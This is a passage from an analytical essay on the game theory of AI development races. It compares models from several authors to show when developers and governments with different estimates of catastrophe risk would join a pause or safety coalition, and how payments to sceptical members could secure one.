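The threshold is only as reliable as the ratio of D to W. Ikaxas considers a ratio of nine conservative, since doom means permanent loss of control and probably extinction. A commenter on the post objected that winning could be at least as good as doom is bad, because the winner might direct the resources of a large part of the universe. Fast progress might also let an individual leader live almost indefinitely instead of dying of old age. If winning were twice as good as doom is bad, the threshold would be 67%.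 Ikaxas replied that few government decision-makers take life extension into account, though the heads of AI companies might.

This threshold is the estimate at which a player would keep to the pause instead of exploiting its rival's restraint, so it corresponds to the 7.5% and 10% in the four-actor example. It differs from a break-even estimate because, in the model, a joint pause benefits both players at any p above zero. Racing together gives neither an expected advantage and exposes both to disaster. The leaders in the four-actor example give something up, such as revenue, even when they slow down together, so they also need a minimum estimate to gain from a pact at all.

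### How sure each side must be of the other

A player whose estimate exactly equals Ikaxas's threshold would pause only if it were certain that its rival would do the same. The payoffs in the table also show how much confidence a more worried player needs. If t is the chance that the rival pauses, pausing is the better choice when

t > (1 − p)W / (pD)

A player that thinks catastrophe is more likely can accept a less reliable promise. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, a player that puts the risk at 10% must be certain that the promise will be kept. At 20% it needs to be only 44% sure, and at 50% only 11% sure.

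Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, make the same argument about states. They call the race a trust dilemma, which is another name for a stag hunt. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. With these payoffs, a state should cooperate if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will. The payoffs are not estimates, but they show why Katzke and Futerman think checks on compliance that are far from perfect could still support an agreement.

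One argument against racing to build superintelligence is that the assumption behind the race is also a reason to avoid it. People who want the United States to race assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. If so, a rival would have reason to attack the project before it was finished. Loss of control would also threaten the state that built the system, and the few people who controlled it could overwhelm that state's democratic institutions. A government that thinks loss of control unlikely might still want a pact because it fears war or a coup. Its estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe would then understate its interest in restraint.

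Katzke and Futerman also show how a state that fears superintelligence can still decide to build it. Suppose the United States puts the chance of losing control of its own superintelligence at 10%, and thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not. If it regards Chinese dominance as just as bad as extinction, it will build, because a 10% chance of the worst outcome is better than a 20% chance. If an agreement cut the chance of a Chinese project to 5%, the United States would prefer to wait, even though it still put the risk of losing control at 10%.

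This result depends heavily on treating foreign dominance as equal to extinction. Suppose the United States thought dominance only 40% as bad, and thought China just as likely as itself to lose control. On a scale where extinction is 100, the expected harm would be 9.2 from leaving the field to China and 10 from building. The United States would then hold back even without an agreement.

### When the two sides see different dangers

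*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, replaces the choice between building and pausing with a choice of speed. Two countries each develop artificial general intelligence (AGI, which could do most human mental work) either at a baseline pace or at an accelerated pace with less attention to risk. One of them is certain to develop AGI first. If only one country accelerates, the other has a chance x, less than one half, of being first. If either accelerates, both bear an expected loss from the extra danger.

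A country whose rival keeps to the baseline pace will do the same if

shared cost > (0.5 − x) × (payoff for coming first − payoff for coming second)

Suppose that coming first is worth 100 and coming second 40, and that x is 30%. Accelerating against a rival that stays at the baseline then raises a country's chance of coming first from 50% to 70%, which is worth 0.2 × 60 = 12. If a catastrophe would be a loss of 100, acceleration must add at least 12 percentage points to the risk before mutual restraint can last. With a smaller increase, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and with a larger one it is a coordination problem in which mutual restraint and mutual acceleration are both stable.

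In a second version of the model, the countries choose a pace and keep to it over many rounds. AGI may arrive in any round, so what the countries earn before then also matters. Suppose the shared cost is only 5 and AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round. Restraint can still last if a country whose rival keeps to the baseline pace earns about 0.8 more per round by doing the same than by accelerating. This could happen if, for example, customers paid extra for reliable systems. If acceleration earns more before AGI arrives, as it well might, restraint requires a higher shared cost.

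Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries have the same information and perceive the risks alike, and they name differing perceptions as a limitation. Their payoffs still show what would happen if perceptions differed. Suppose one country puts the shared cost at 20 and the other at 5. With a threshold of 12, the less worried country accelerates whatever its rival does. The more worried country would keep to the baseline if its rival did, but since its rival accelerates, it gains 12 by accelerating too. It would do so even if it put the shared cost at 50, so the less worried country can decide the outcome for both.

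In RAND's more recent work, cooperation also depends on shared danger. Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) starts from a game in which the United States and China sabotage each other, although cooperation would bring the most growth. Root finds that adding powerful new weapons, repeated rounds or pre-emptive strikes makes the rivalry worse, while existential and systemic risks that accumulate over time could create conditions for cooperation.

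### A leader and a laggard

Real rivals are rarely level. In their model of when an AI treaty would last, Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, of their work on AI chips with built-in compliance checks, give cooperation a value of 1 and both defeat and catastrophe a value of 0. Winning the race safely is worth U, and w is an actor's chance of winning if it races. It should join, or stay in, the treaty if U × (1 − p) × w is less than 1, which gives a threshold of

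p > 1 − 1 / (U × w)

If winning is worth 1.5, an actor with an even chance of winning should join however low its risk estimate. A leader with an 80% chance should join only if its estimate is at least 16.7%, and one certain to win only if it is at least 33.3%. (Aarne and Petrie print the threshold for a certain winner as 1/U, where U is the value of winning. That would be 67%, but their inequality gives 1 − 1/U.) With their main illustrative values, a 10% risk and a prize of 1.5, a leader with an 80% chance would refuse, because racing would be worth 1.08 to it and joining only 1. They suggest that such a leader might still join, and it would if the prize were worth 1.35 or the laggard offered enough concessions.

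Roussel and colleagues reach almost the opposite conclusion, because in their model the leading state, or frontrunner, is often more willing to pause than the laggard. The model has a fixed 15% risk from racing and a cost of catastrophe, C, measured relative to the value of a safe win. Each state has one threshold for pausing when its rival pauses and another for when its rival races. Comparing C with these thresholds gives four possible outcomes, which they call worlds. The table shows the values of C that produce each world, calculated from the formulas in their appendix for a winner-takes-all race with little technological uncertainty.

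| World | Stable outcome | Evenly matched states | Frontrunner has a 90% chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | C below 1.6 | C below 1.0 |
| Trust | Both pause or both race | C from 1.6 to 8.9 | Does not occur |
| Subversion | Frontrunner pauses, laggard races | Does not occur | C from 1.0 to 3.7 |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | C above 8.9 | C above 3.7 |

In the Subversion world with C at 2, if both states race, the frontrunner has a 90% chance of winning and the risk of catastrophe is 15%. If the frontrunner pauses, its chance of winning falls to 67%, but the risk falls to 5% because its own system would then be safe and only the laggard's could cause a catastrophe. The frontrunner accepts this trade. The laggard keeps racing because its chance of winning has risen from 10% to 33%. In the surplus formula, the frontrunner's pause alone achieves an r of about two-thirds,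 compared with a tenth for either leader in the four-actor example.

The two models' results for the leader differ because restraint means different things in them. Aarne and Petrie assume an agreement that preserves the existing balance of power, so the leader gives up its likely victory. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a state that pauses can still win. If both states pause, the frontrunner keeps its 90% chance of winning and avoids the risk of losing control. A leader therefore needs a higher estimate of catastrophe risk to accept a pact that takes away its lead than to accept one that preserves it while everyone proceeds more carefully. A pact that freezes the leader's advantage is less attractive to a laggard that hopes to catch up.

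Less competitive conditions lower the thresholds. For evenly matched states, reducing the winner's advantage from 1 to 0.7 cuts the lowest C at which a joint pause is stable from 1.6 to about 0.8. Doubling the technological uncertainty has about the same effect. Roussel and colleagues describe this uncertainty as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible. But one state always wins in their equations, so the uncertainty instead makes a speed advantage less decisive.

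Roussel and colleagues argue that states increasingly fear losing control, citing open letters, opinion polls and new government safety institutes. These may be signs of growing concern, but they don't measure C, which depends on how governments view both catastrophe and winning. They also assume that the two states agree about C, although they expect disagreement to matter. Each state has its own thresholds, so its own view of C would determine its choice. Even a frontrunner that feared catastrophe could not bring about a joint pause if the laggard put C at 3.

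### When the race is already under way

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that fear of catastrophe may do nothing to slow a race that has begun. Two actors are close to deploying AGI, and each must choose whether to deploy first or let the other do so. The leader pays for deployment and wins the prize if its system is safe. The follower pays nothing and, in the winner-takes-all case, gets nothing. If the leader's system is unsafe, both suffer the same loss, D.

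Suppose the prize is worth 15, deployment costs 10, the system has a 90% chance of being safe, and a catastrophe would mean a loss of 100 for each actor. The leader can expect 0.9 × 15 − 10 − 0.1 × 100, which is −6.5, and the follower can expect −10. Both expect to lose, but deploying first is better by 3.5. If the loss from a catastrophe were 1,000, the payoffs would be −96.5 and −100, still 3.5 apart. The expected loss from catastrophe is the same in both payoffs, so it doesn't affect the choice between them. Tan calls this the cancellation effect.

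An actor with no rival would deploy AGI only once the prize reached about 22. In the race, each actor deploys once the prize passes about 11. Tan calls the range between these thresholds the "suicide region". It widens as the catastrophe gets worse, because a larger D raises the threshold for an actor with no rival but doesn't change the threshold in the race. With D at 1,000, the range runs from 11 to 122. Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which a side that does not strike first can expect to survive, so a more destructive war makes both sides more cautious.

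Things get worse if an actor thinks that its own system is safer than its rival's. Deploying first then has a further benefit, which Tan calls the saviour premium:

saviour premium = D × (own safety − rival's safety)

If the actor puts its own system's chance of being safe at 90% and its rival's at 80%, the premium is 100 × 0.1 = 10, which raises the advantage of deploying first from 3.5 to 13.5. The premium alone covers the cost of deployment, so the actor would deploy first even if the prize were worth nothing to it. Raising D to 1,000 raises the premium to 100, so greater fear of catastrophe now strengthens the incentive to race.

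Two rivals can each believe they are the safer one, though at most one can be right. Tan sees this reasoning in the public statements of Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, each of whom has justified building advanced AI partly by citing the dangers of leaving it to others. Tan also predicts that the fear caused by a limited AI disaster would not by itself stop the race, and that the disaster might speed it up if each side blamed the other's standards. The premium can also be negative. An actor that thinks its own system is 80% safe and its rival's is 90% safe would rather let the rival deploy.

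The cancellation effect is consistent with the stag-hunt models, where it also occurs whenever the rival races. In Ikaxas's table, D drops out of the comparison when the rival builds. In the model by Abraham and colleagues, accelerating against an accelerating rival is worth 12 however large the shared cost. The stag-hunt models allow mutual restraint because both countries choose a pace before the race begins, while Tan takes the rival's acceleration as given and compares only deploying first with coming second.

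In the four-actor example, restraint by one leader removes a tenth of the danger even if the other leader races, so the risk does not cancel completely. Ikaxas makes a similar point in reply to a comment on *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, arguing that if a system built by the loser could also cause doom, a player could reduce the danger by pausing alone and would do so at high enough values of p.

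Tan concludes that voluntary pauses are unlikely to work because they leave the payoffs unchanged, and proposes sharing the prize or making unsafe deployers liable. But a pact that holds the rival back does change the choice. The actor in the example would then wait, because waiting is worth 0 and deploying is worth −6.5. Tan accepts that this can happen if reliable monitoring shows that a rival is far from deployment. The pressure to deploy returns as the rival gets closer to deploying, and an actor that learns it is about to lose might rush out an unsafe system.

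### When a high estimate predicts willingness to join

An actor with a high risk estimate will probably join if it expects the pact to restrain its rival and considers any frontier system dangerous, including its own. A high estimate doesn't reliably predict joining if the actor expects the rival to race anyway or thinks most of the danger comes from the rival's system. The actor may also refuse if it is behind but has a fair chance of overtaking, or if it values winning almost as much as it fears catastrophe.

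Confidence in the rival matters so much because the size of the catastrophe, D, cancels out of the actor's decision completely only when the rival is certain to deploy. In the example from Tan's model, where both systems are 90% safe, suppose there is some chance that the rival will hold back if the actor does. Waiting is then the better choice if that chance is above 35%. Raising D from 100 to 1,000 lowers this threshold to 3.5%, which makes the actor much readier to wait.

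An actor that thinks its own system is safer than its rival's needs far more reassurance that the rival will wait. If it puts its own system at 90% safe and its rival's at 80%, it should wait only if it is more than 67.5% sure that the rival will too. Raising D to 1,000 lowers this threshold only to about 52%, and no catastrophe, however large, would lower it below 50%.

A single figure for p can hide this difference. Suppose one leader thinks its own system has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and its rival's a 20% chance, with each equally likely to come first. Another leader puts the chance at 15% for both systems. Both leaders would give a p of 15%, and a fully effective pact would spare each an expected loss of 15. With the same prize and deployment cost as before, the leader that thinks its own system is safer would hold back only if it were at least 67.5% sure that its rival would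 too. The other leader would need to be only about 18% sure.

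## Finding the smallest coalition that gains and can cut the risk

A break-even estimate shows whether one actor would accept a particular pact, but a coalition needs several actors to accept the same one. Finding the smallest coalition therefore means testing groups, both for profit and against a minimum standard for r, the fraction of the risk that each group would remove. The search has six steps:

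1. List the possible groups by size, starting with single actors, then pairs, then threes.
2. Estimate r for each group, and set aside any group that falls short of the standard.
3. Work out each member's perceived surplus, p × r × L − c.
4. If payments are impossible, keep the group only if no member's surplus is below zero.
5. If payments are possible, add up the members' surpluses and keep the group if the total is at least zero.
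6. Stop at the first size at which any group passes, after testing every group of that size.

When members can pay each other, their total gain matters because those that gain can compensate those that lose. If the total is negative, no set of payments leaves every member at zero or above. This assumes that money passes between members without loss and that they all measure gains in the same units.

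Economists who study climate treaties search in a similar order. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method of forming a coalition of a given size, checking whether any country would rather leave or join, and then adding one more country. Most of that literature treats countries as identical, so it doesn't matter which of them sign. When actors differ, each possible group has to be tested separately. Four actors can form 15 groups, ten can form 1,023, and twenty can form more than a million.

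The analyst has fewer groups to check when some members are indispensable. In the four-actor example, any group that lacks A or B has an r of at most 0.1, so requiring an r of at least one half leaves only the four groups that contain both leaders. If the leaders' combined surplus is below zero, the analyst can add the other actors in order of surplus, largest first, until the total reaches zero.

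Building a coalition one member at a time is less reliable. Grabisch and colleagues do this in their model, where countries join or leave one by one until none wants to change its choice. In the four-actor baseline, this process would never start because neither leader gains by going first.

### Four sets of estimates

Only the four hypothetical actors' risk estimates change between cases. Their costs (6 for A, 8 for B, 3 for C and 1 for D) and the loss of 100 stay the same. The table gives each group's total surplus. C and D each bear their own cost of restraint if they join.

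| Group | r | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Case 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates of A, B, C, D | | 10, 10, 10, 10% | 19, 1, 10, 10% | 12, 1, 17, 10% | 70, 1, 70, 70% |
| A alone | 0.1 | −5 | −4.1 | −4.8 | 1 |
| B alone | 0.1 | −7 | −7.9 | −7.9 | B refuses |
| A and B | 0.9 | 4 | 4 | −2.3 | B refuses |
| A, B and C | 0.9 | 10 | 10 | 10 | B refuses |
| A, B and D | 0.9 | 12 | 12 | 5.7 | B refuses |
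| A, C and D | 0.1 | −7 | −6.1 | −6.1 | 11 |
| All four | 0.9 | 18 | 18 | 18 | B refuses |

The other eight groups all have negative totals in the first three cases. When C and D join the leaders, the total usually rises because it includes C and D's benefit from the lower risk, which they would also get without joining.

Case 1 is the baseline, in which the pair passes without a payment.

In case 2, A is much more worried and B has almost stopped worrying. The pact is worth 17.1 to A and 0.9 to B. After their costs, A gains 11.1 and B loses 7.1, so the total is still 4. B won't sign unless A pays it at least 7.1. A can afford this, so the smallest profitable coalition is still the pair. Without payments, no coalition is profitable, because B loses in every group, A loses in every group without B, and C and D have no effect on the risk by themselves.

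Grabisch and colleagues have a worked example with the same pattern, in which pollution harms only some countries. A coalition chooses the emissions that are best for its members as a whole. If two countries are alike except that only one is vulnerable, and the benefit and damage parameters all equal 1, cooperation raises the vulnerable country's payoff by 0.56 and lowers the other's by 0.22. The pair gains overall, but the country that pollution doesn't harm has no reason to join without compensation, much like an actor that puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at zero.

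The four actors' estimates in case 3 again average 10%, but C and D now account for more of the total. A gains only 4.8 from the pact and B still loses 7.1, which leaves the pair 2.3 short. C would gain 12.3 by joining and D would gain 8, so either could cover the shortfall. The smallest profitable coalition is therefore A and B plus either C or D. Since C and D contribute only money, the leaders could let the one that joins pay without restraining itself, which would save 3 for C or 1 for D. The agreement would still need one of them to fund it. Without payments, case 3 has no profitable coalition, for the same reasons as case 2.

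In case 4, A, C and D all put the risk at 70%, while B puts it at 1% and refuses to join on any terms. If A alone exercises restraint, it gains 7 and gives up 6, for a net gain of 1. By the profit test, the smallest coalition is therefore A alone, a position Olson called privileged. But A's restraint removes only a tenth of the risk, lowering it from 70% to 63% by A's own estimate. C and D can join A and gain too, but this doesn't lower the risk any further. No group without B can remove more than a tenth, so none meets a standard of cutting the risk by half, however high its members think the risk is.

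*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that the United States should pursue both unilateral and cooperative safety efforts. In case 4, A has reason to make the unilateral effort, but most of the possible risk reduction depends on cooperation with B.

B's risk estimate alone can't explain its refusal. Even an actor that put the risk at zero would lose only 8 by joining, its whole cost of restraint. A, C and D would each gain 56 if B's restraint raised r from 0.1 to 0.9, so they could offer B far more than 8. If B still refuses, its cost may be higher than the others think, or it may not trust them to pay. A government might also refuse any payment because it regards its position in AI as a matter of national security.

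### What the sum of the estimates decides

When all members face the same loss, their surpluses add up to

total surplus = r × L × (sum of members' risk estimates) − (sum of members' costs)

Members' estimates affect a coalition's total surplus only through their sum. For A and B, r × L is 90 and the costs are 14, so their estimates must add up to at least 15.6% for the pair to break even. The total surplus is 4 whether the two estimates are 10% and 10%, 19% and 1%, or 20% and 0%. A's estimate must be at least 14.6% if B puts the risk at 1%, and only one percentage point higher if B thinks there is no risk.

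If losses differ, each estimate counts in proportion to its holder's loss.

The sum covers only the coalition's members, so it matters which actor holds which estimate. The four estimates in case 3 can be assigned to the four actors in 24 ways. In 12 of these, neither leader, A or B, is at 1%, and both gain without payments. In another four, one leader is at 1% and the other at 17%, so the worried leader can pay the sceptical one. In the remaining eight, one leader is at 1% and the other is at 10% or 12%, and the pair needs money from C or D. Disagreement enlarges the smallest coalition only when an indispensable member is sceptical and the other indispensable members cannot pay it enough to join.

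Disagreement about the risk can also make the smallest coalition that passes smaller. If all four actors put the risk at 5%, the two leaders are 5 short, and both three-member coalitions that include them also fall short. Only the coalition of all four passes, with a total of exactly zero. Suppose instead that A puts the risk at 15%, B at 1%, and C and D at 2% each. The average is still 5%, but the leaders' estimates add up to 16%, and the two of them pass on their own with 0.4 to spare. Readers of a survey that reported only the average could not tell these two cases apart.

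These totals show which deals the members would sign, but they are a poor guide to how much good a deal would do. In case 2, if B is right about the risk, the pact's risk reduction is worth 1.8 to the two leaders combined, and they give up 14 to get it. If A is right, it is worth 34.2. Both sign because each judges the deal by its own estimate. *Cooperative games with uncertainty* (2026), a survey of coalition theory, describes a model by Ieong and Shoham in which agents agree in advance how to divide a coalition's worth in each possible state of the world. Those agents can have different information, but they all start from the same prior probabilities, an assumption the four-actor example drops.

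### Predicting what outsiders will do

The value of r for a group depends on how everyone outside it reacts. In *Coalitional Power and Public Goods*, Ray and Vohra (2001) give an example with four identical regions that all benefit from pollution control. A coalition of s regions produces s² units of control, at a cost of s²/2 to each member. If all four regions cooperate, each gets 16 − 8 = 8. A region that stays out gets 9.5 if the other three cooperate, but only 3.5 if they all act separately. Ray and Vohra find that the other three would cooperate, so one region stays out even though all four could sign a binding agreement.

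In the AI example, r is 0.1 for A alone because B is assumed to keep racing. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. According to the University of Chicago policy school's account of the paper (UChicago Harris, 2026), a firm that credibly commits to going slower should lead its competitors to slow down too. If B responded this way, r for A alone would be above 0.1. If B instead sped up to exploit A's pause, r could fall below 0.1.

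In some models, a lone leader's restraint removes no risk because the danger depends on whoever is least careful. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) analyzes one such case.

### How the least cautious actor can set the risk

In Polborn's model, two or more players each choose how loosely to restrict their own version of a new technology, such as AI. Looser limits make a system stronger. They also make it more dangerous, because at some unknown level of looseness the technology causes a catastrophe that strikes every player. Only the loosest system matters for the risk. If there is no catastrophe, the players compete for a prize, and the player with the strongest system has the best chance of winning. Each player's expected payoff is

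(1 − risk) × (chance of winning) × (value of winning) − risk

where the loss from a catastrophe counts as 1.

A player whose limits are tighter than a rival's can loosen them to match without adding any danger, because the rival has already set the level of risk. Doing so improves the player's chance of winning, so in equilibrium all players choose the same level of risk, even if they value the prize very differently.

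Several common levels of risk may be equilibria. Removing all limits is always one, because a player that kept its limits while the others removed theirs would lose ground without preventing anything. A safer level is an equilibrium only if no player wants to exceed it. The most reckless player, the one that values winning most, has the most to gain from exceeding it, so if that player is content to stay at the safer level, the others are too. Whether a safer level is an equilibrium therefore depends only on the most reckless player, however cautious the others are.

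Polborn also solves a version in which the risk rises in proportion to looseness. With N players, a most reckless player that values winning at v, and a number a that measures how decisive a stronger system is, the lowest risk that can be an equilibrium is

1 / (1 + N² × (1 + v/N) / ((N − 1) × a × v))

unless removing all limits would itself carry a lower risk than this. Take two players and set v at 0.1, so that winning is worth only a tenth of what a catastrophe would cost. If a is 3, a player whose system is 10% stronger than its rival's wins 57% of the time, and the safest equilibrium has a 6.7% risk of catastrophe. If a is 30, the same advantage wins about 95% of the time, and the risk rises to 42%. If a stays at 3 but one player values winning at 0.5, the risk is 23%, even if the other player hardly cares about winning.

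Polborn's players agree about the danger and differ only in how they value the prize. Extending the result to players with different risk estimates is an inference, but the same reasoning applies. Suppose that A and B both value winning at 0.1, a is 3, and A thinks every degree of looseness is ten times as dangerous as B does. B does not want to loosen its limits past the point where it sees a 6.7% risk. A sees a 67% risk at that point but still matches B, because tighter limits on A alone would not reduce the danger.

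If the AI race worked exactly like this, r would be zero for any group that left out one of the leaders. A would then lose 6 by restraining itself in case 4, instead of gaining 1. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) uses a similar model, in which two firms choose when to stop developing a technology. The current risk depends only on the most advanced system, so the danger continues until both firms have stopped. The four-actor example is slightly more hopeful, since either leader can remove a tenth of the risk alone. That might be realistic if each leader's system could cause a separate disaster.

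Polborn notes that Jack Hirshleifer found earlier that volunteers are comparatively good at supplying weakest-link goods, where the smallest contribution decides how much everyone gets. Competition undermines this result, because a cautious player also gives up some of its chance of winning. Caparrós and Finus, in *Public good agreements under the weakest-link technology*, find that players need an agreement to supply such goods only if they are unequal, and that unequal players can't sustain one without payments. With payments, inequality can even help. Similarly, in Cases 2 and 3, a small coalition forms with payments and none forms without them.

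### More rivals and more chances of error

In Polborn's model, a race can be most dangerous with two players. With v at 0.1 and a at 3, the lowest equilibrium risk is 6.7% with two players, 6.1% with three and 2.6% with ten. A player that loosens its limits bears the full loss from a catastrophe, however many others suffer it too. But it gains less from loosening them when there are more players, because a small advantage is less likely to beat everyone else. This result holds as long as no player values winning more than it fears a catastrophe.

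Other models give the opposite result. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that splitting a fixed pool of industry resources among more firms raises the risk, because each firm devotes a larger share of its resources to speed. In an earlier model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (abstract in the forum post *A model of AI development*), extra teams can also increase the danger, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. Only the winning team's precautions matter in that model, whereas in Polborn's any player's system can cause the catastrophe.

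Polborn's comparison also holds the most reckless player fixed as the field grows, but a newcomer might be more reckless than anyone already in the race. Suppose each developer's risk estimate is drawn at random from a uniform distribution between 0 and 20%. The expected average is 10% however many developers there are, but the expected lowest estimate falls from 6.7% with two developers to 3.3% with five and 1.8% with ten.

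Some of these low estimates will be mistakes. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call the resulting problem the unilateralist's curse. When several actors can each take a step that affects them all, and each relies on its own judgement of whether the step is safe, the most optimistic of them decides for everyone. If each of ten developers has an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system to be safe, there is a 40% chance that at least one will build it. With two developers, the chance is just under 10%.

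This can happen without rivalry, even among developers who all want the same outcome. In Polborn's model, by contrast, the players may understand the danger perfectly and still accept it for the sake of the prize. The two problems also need different remedies. A developer that cares only about safety and finds that it alone wants to go ahead has reason to doubt its judgement, and Bostrom and colleagues suggest that it should often defer to the group. B might ask why it puts the risk at 1% when everyone else puts it at 70%. Deferring would be a mistake if B had better evidence, or if the others had all relied on the same bad argument. It also would not remove the temptation to win, which is the problem in Polborn's model.

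The size of a coalition depends mostly on how many actors are indispensable. Suppose that a third leader enters the example with the same cost (8) and estimate (1%) as B, and that r reaches 0.9 only if all three restrain themselves. Their costs add up to 22, so their estimates must add up to at least 24.4%. A would have to put the risk at 22.4% or more to make up for both sceptics' low estimates, compared with 14.6% if B were the only sceptic.

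### A coalition that brings in the rest

A small group might achieve more if its example changed what others wanted to do. In *Interdependent Security*, Heal and Kunreuther (2004) study cases in which each actor's safety depends partly on others' precautions. They define a critical coalition as a group whose members give everyone else reason to take precautions by taking precautions themselves. A minimum critical coalition has the fewest members of any critical coalition, so it no longer works if any member is removed.

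In one of their examples, three airlines can each pay for strict baggage checks, which do not cover bags transferred from other airlines. The checks would cost airlines 1 and 2 85 each, and airline 3 200. Losing a plane costs 1,000. The example uses unrealistically high probabilities to keep the arithmetic simple. Airline 1 has a 10% chance of loading a bomb that destroys its own plane, so checks would be worth 100 to it if there were no other danger. But if the other airlines don't check their bags, there is a 37% chance that a transferred bomb will destroy the plane anyway. Checks are then worth only 63 to airline 1, less than they cost. Airline 2 is in the same position, and airline 3 doesn't gain from acting alone either, so none of the airlines pays for checks.

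Most of the danger to airlines 1 and 2 comes from airline 3. If a regulator makes airline 3 introduce checks, the chance that a transferred bomb destroys airline 1's plane falls to 10%, and airline 1's own checks become worth 90. Since they cost 85, it introduces them, and so does airline 2. Airlines 1 and 2 each cut their expected loss from 433 to 85, the cost of the checks. Airline 3's expected loss also falls, from 352 to 200.

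This kind of tipping is possible only because a plane can't be destroyed twice. An airline gains little by removing one threat if another is likely to destroy the plane anyway, so it gains more once other airlines have dealt with their own threats. Heal and Kunreuther show that no minimum critical coalition exists if damages add up. Under their assumptions, the minimum critical coalition consists of the actors that impose the greatest risk on others, and persuading them is the cheapest way to get everyone to join.

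A critical coalition can be smaller than a profitable one. In case 1, the smallest profitable coalition has two members, but either leader could bring in the other by acting first. Both leaders' estimates are high enough for each to match the other's restraint, though B's is only just high enough. Nothing would tip C or D, whose restraint doesn't affect the risk. The leader that goes first could lose if the other doesn't follow; A, for example, would lose 5. Members of a profitable coalition, by contrast, gain even if no outsider follows them.

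Tipping can also happen in stages. If airline 2's checks cost 95 instead of 85, it will not introduce them when only airline 3 has. But airline 1 still responds by introducing checks, and once both of the others have them, airline 2's checks are worth 100 to it, so it introduces them too. AI developers with different risk estimates might join a coalition in a similar sequence, with the most worried following first, as long as each new member made restraint more valuable to the next.

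Such a sequence can't bring in a firm sceptic, an actor that would refuse even if everyone else had already joined. In Heal and Kunreuther's airline case, precautions are most attractive to an actor when all the others take them, so an actor that declines then will also decline when fewer do. In cases 2 to 4, B puts the risk at 1%. If A, C and D all restrain themselves, B's restraint would raise r from 0.1 to 0.9, which is worth 0.8 to B and costs it 8. If A races, B's restraint is worth only 0.1. Nothing the others do with their own AI programmes can make restraint worth its cost to B. B would join A without a payment only if it raised its estimate to 10% or cut its cost to 0.8.

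Even the suspicion that a rival is a firm sceptic can prevent restraint. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh let each firm fear that its rival is "crazy", meaning that it will never stop. A leader with a very low risk estimate would behave the same way without being irrational. With the values from one of the paper's illustrations, if each firm thinks there is less than about a 9% chance that its rival is willing to stop, then in every equilibrium both race until disaster strikes. Between about 9% and 17%, they might stop together or race forever. Above 17%, racing forever is no longer an equilibrium for two firms that are both willing to stop, although they may still fail to stop with some probability. A leader that would accept restraint therefore has reason to make that known to its rival.

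## Setting the payments to sceptical members

In case 3, leader A puts the risk of catastrophe at 12%, leader B at 1% and the non-developer D at 10%, and the leaders need D's money because A's gain is too small to cover B's loss. A sceptic such as B will join if somebody makes up the difference between what restraint costs it and what it thinks the lower risk is worth:

least payment = c − p × r × L

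For B this is 8 − 0.9, or 7.1. Another member would give at most its perceived surplus, p × r × L − c, which is 4.8 for A and 8 for D. D could give up to 9 if it paid but did not restrain itself.

As full members, A and D can together offer B up to 12.8. Any payment from 7.1 to 12.8 leaves all three at least as well off, by their own estimates, as they would be without a pact. The exact amount depends on bargaining. If the three divide the 5.7 difference between these limits equally, each gains 1.9, so B receives 9, A pays 2.9 and D pays 6.1. If B receives only its minimum of 7.1, D has to pay at least 2.3 of it and could pay it all.

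C could pay instead of D. This strengthens A's bargaining position, but it also gives C and D each a reason to wait for the other to pay. If pledges became binding only once they totalled 7.1, anyone who pledged early would at least be protected from paying towards a pact that fails.

### What B could gain by refusing

The figure of 7.1 assumes that A will race if B refuses. If A is going to hold back anyway, B can refuse and still enjoy the benefit of A's restraint, which removes a tenth of the risk and is worth 0.1 to B. B's minimum then rises to 7.2. B might also win customers, staff or a technical lead that A has given up. If g is the value of that gain, then

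least payment = c + g − p × (r with B − r without B) × L

With g at 3, B needs 10.2, which A and D can still afford. Once g exceeds 5.6, B needs more than 12.8, and A and D would do better without a pact. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, g corresponds to β, the rate at which one firm's progress reduces the other's profit.

A can keep the price of B's cooperation at 7.1 by making its own restraint conditional on B's. If A paused unconditionally and B remained a sceptic, that price would rise, although the pause might set a good example.

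### What treaty economists found about buying cooperation

Economists who study climate treaties have modelled such payments, which they call transfers, since the 1990s. They usually ask whether any member would gain by leaving, which is a stricter test than profitability. Transfers achieve little among identical countries, because every member has the same reason to leave and none has a surplus to give away. Dong's *Cooperation among Asymmetric Countries* surveys this work and finds that transfers often help when countries differ, although no general theorem covers every case.

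In *Can International Environmental Cooperation Be Bought?*, Fuentes Albero and Rubio Jorge (2008) work out which differences between countries matter. In their model, each country decides whether to sign a treaty. The signatories then choose the emissions that minimise their joint costs, while each outsider minimises its own. Damage rises in proportion to total emissions. If all countries are alike, no treaty with more than three members is stable.

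They then divide the countries into two types. If the types differ only in what it costs them to cut emissions, payments can sustain a coalition of only two countries, one of each type. As more countries sign, the incentive for low-cost countries to leave grows faster than the money available to keep them.

The result is very different if pollution harms some types of country more than others. The table shows how exposed to that harm the paying countries must be, relative to the others, to sustain a treaty of a given size.

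| Countries in the treaty | Relative damage, with one highly exposed payer | Relative damage, with two highly exposed payers |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Up to 3.7 times | Up to 7.9 times |
| 4 | 3.7 to 5.8 times | 7.9 to 18.2 times |
| 6 | 7.9 to 9.9 times | 32 to 51 times |
| 10 | 15.9 to 17.9 times | 129 to 164 times |

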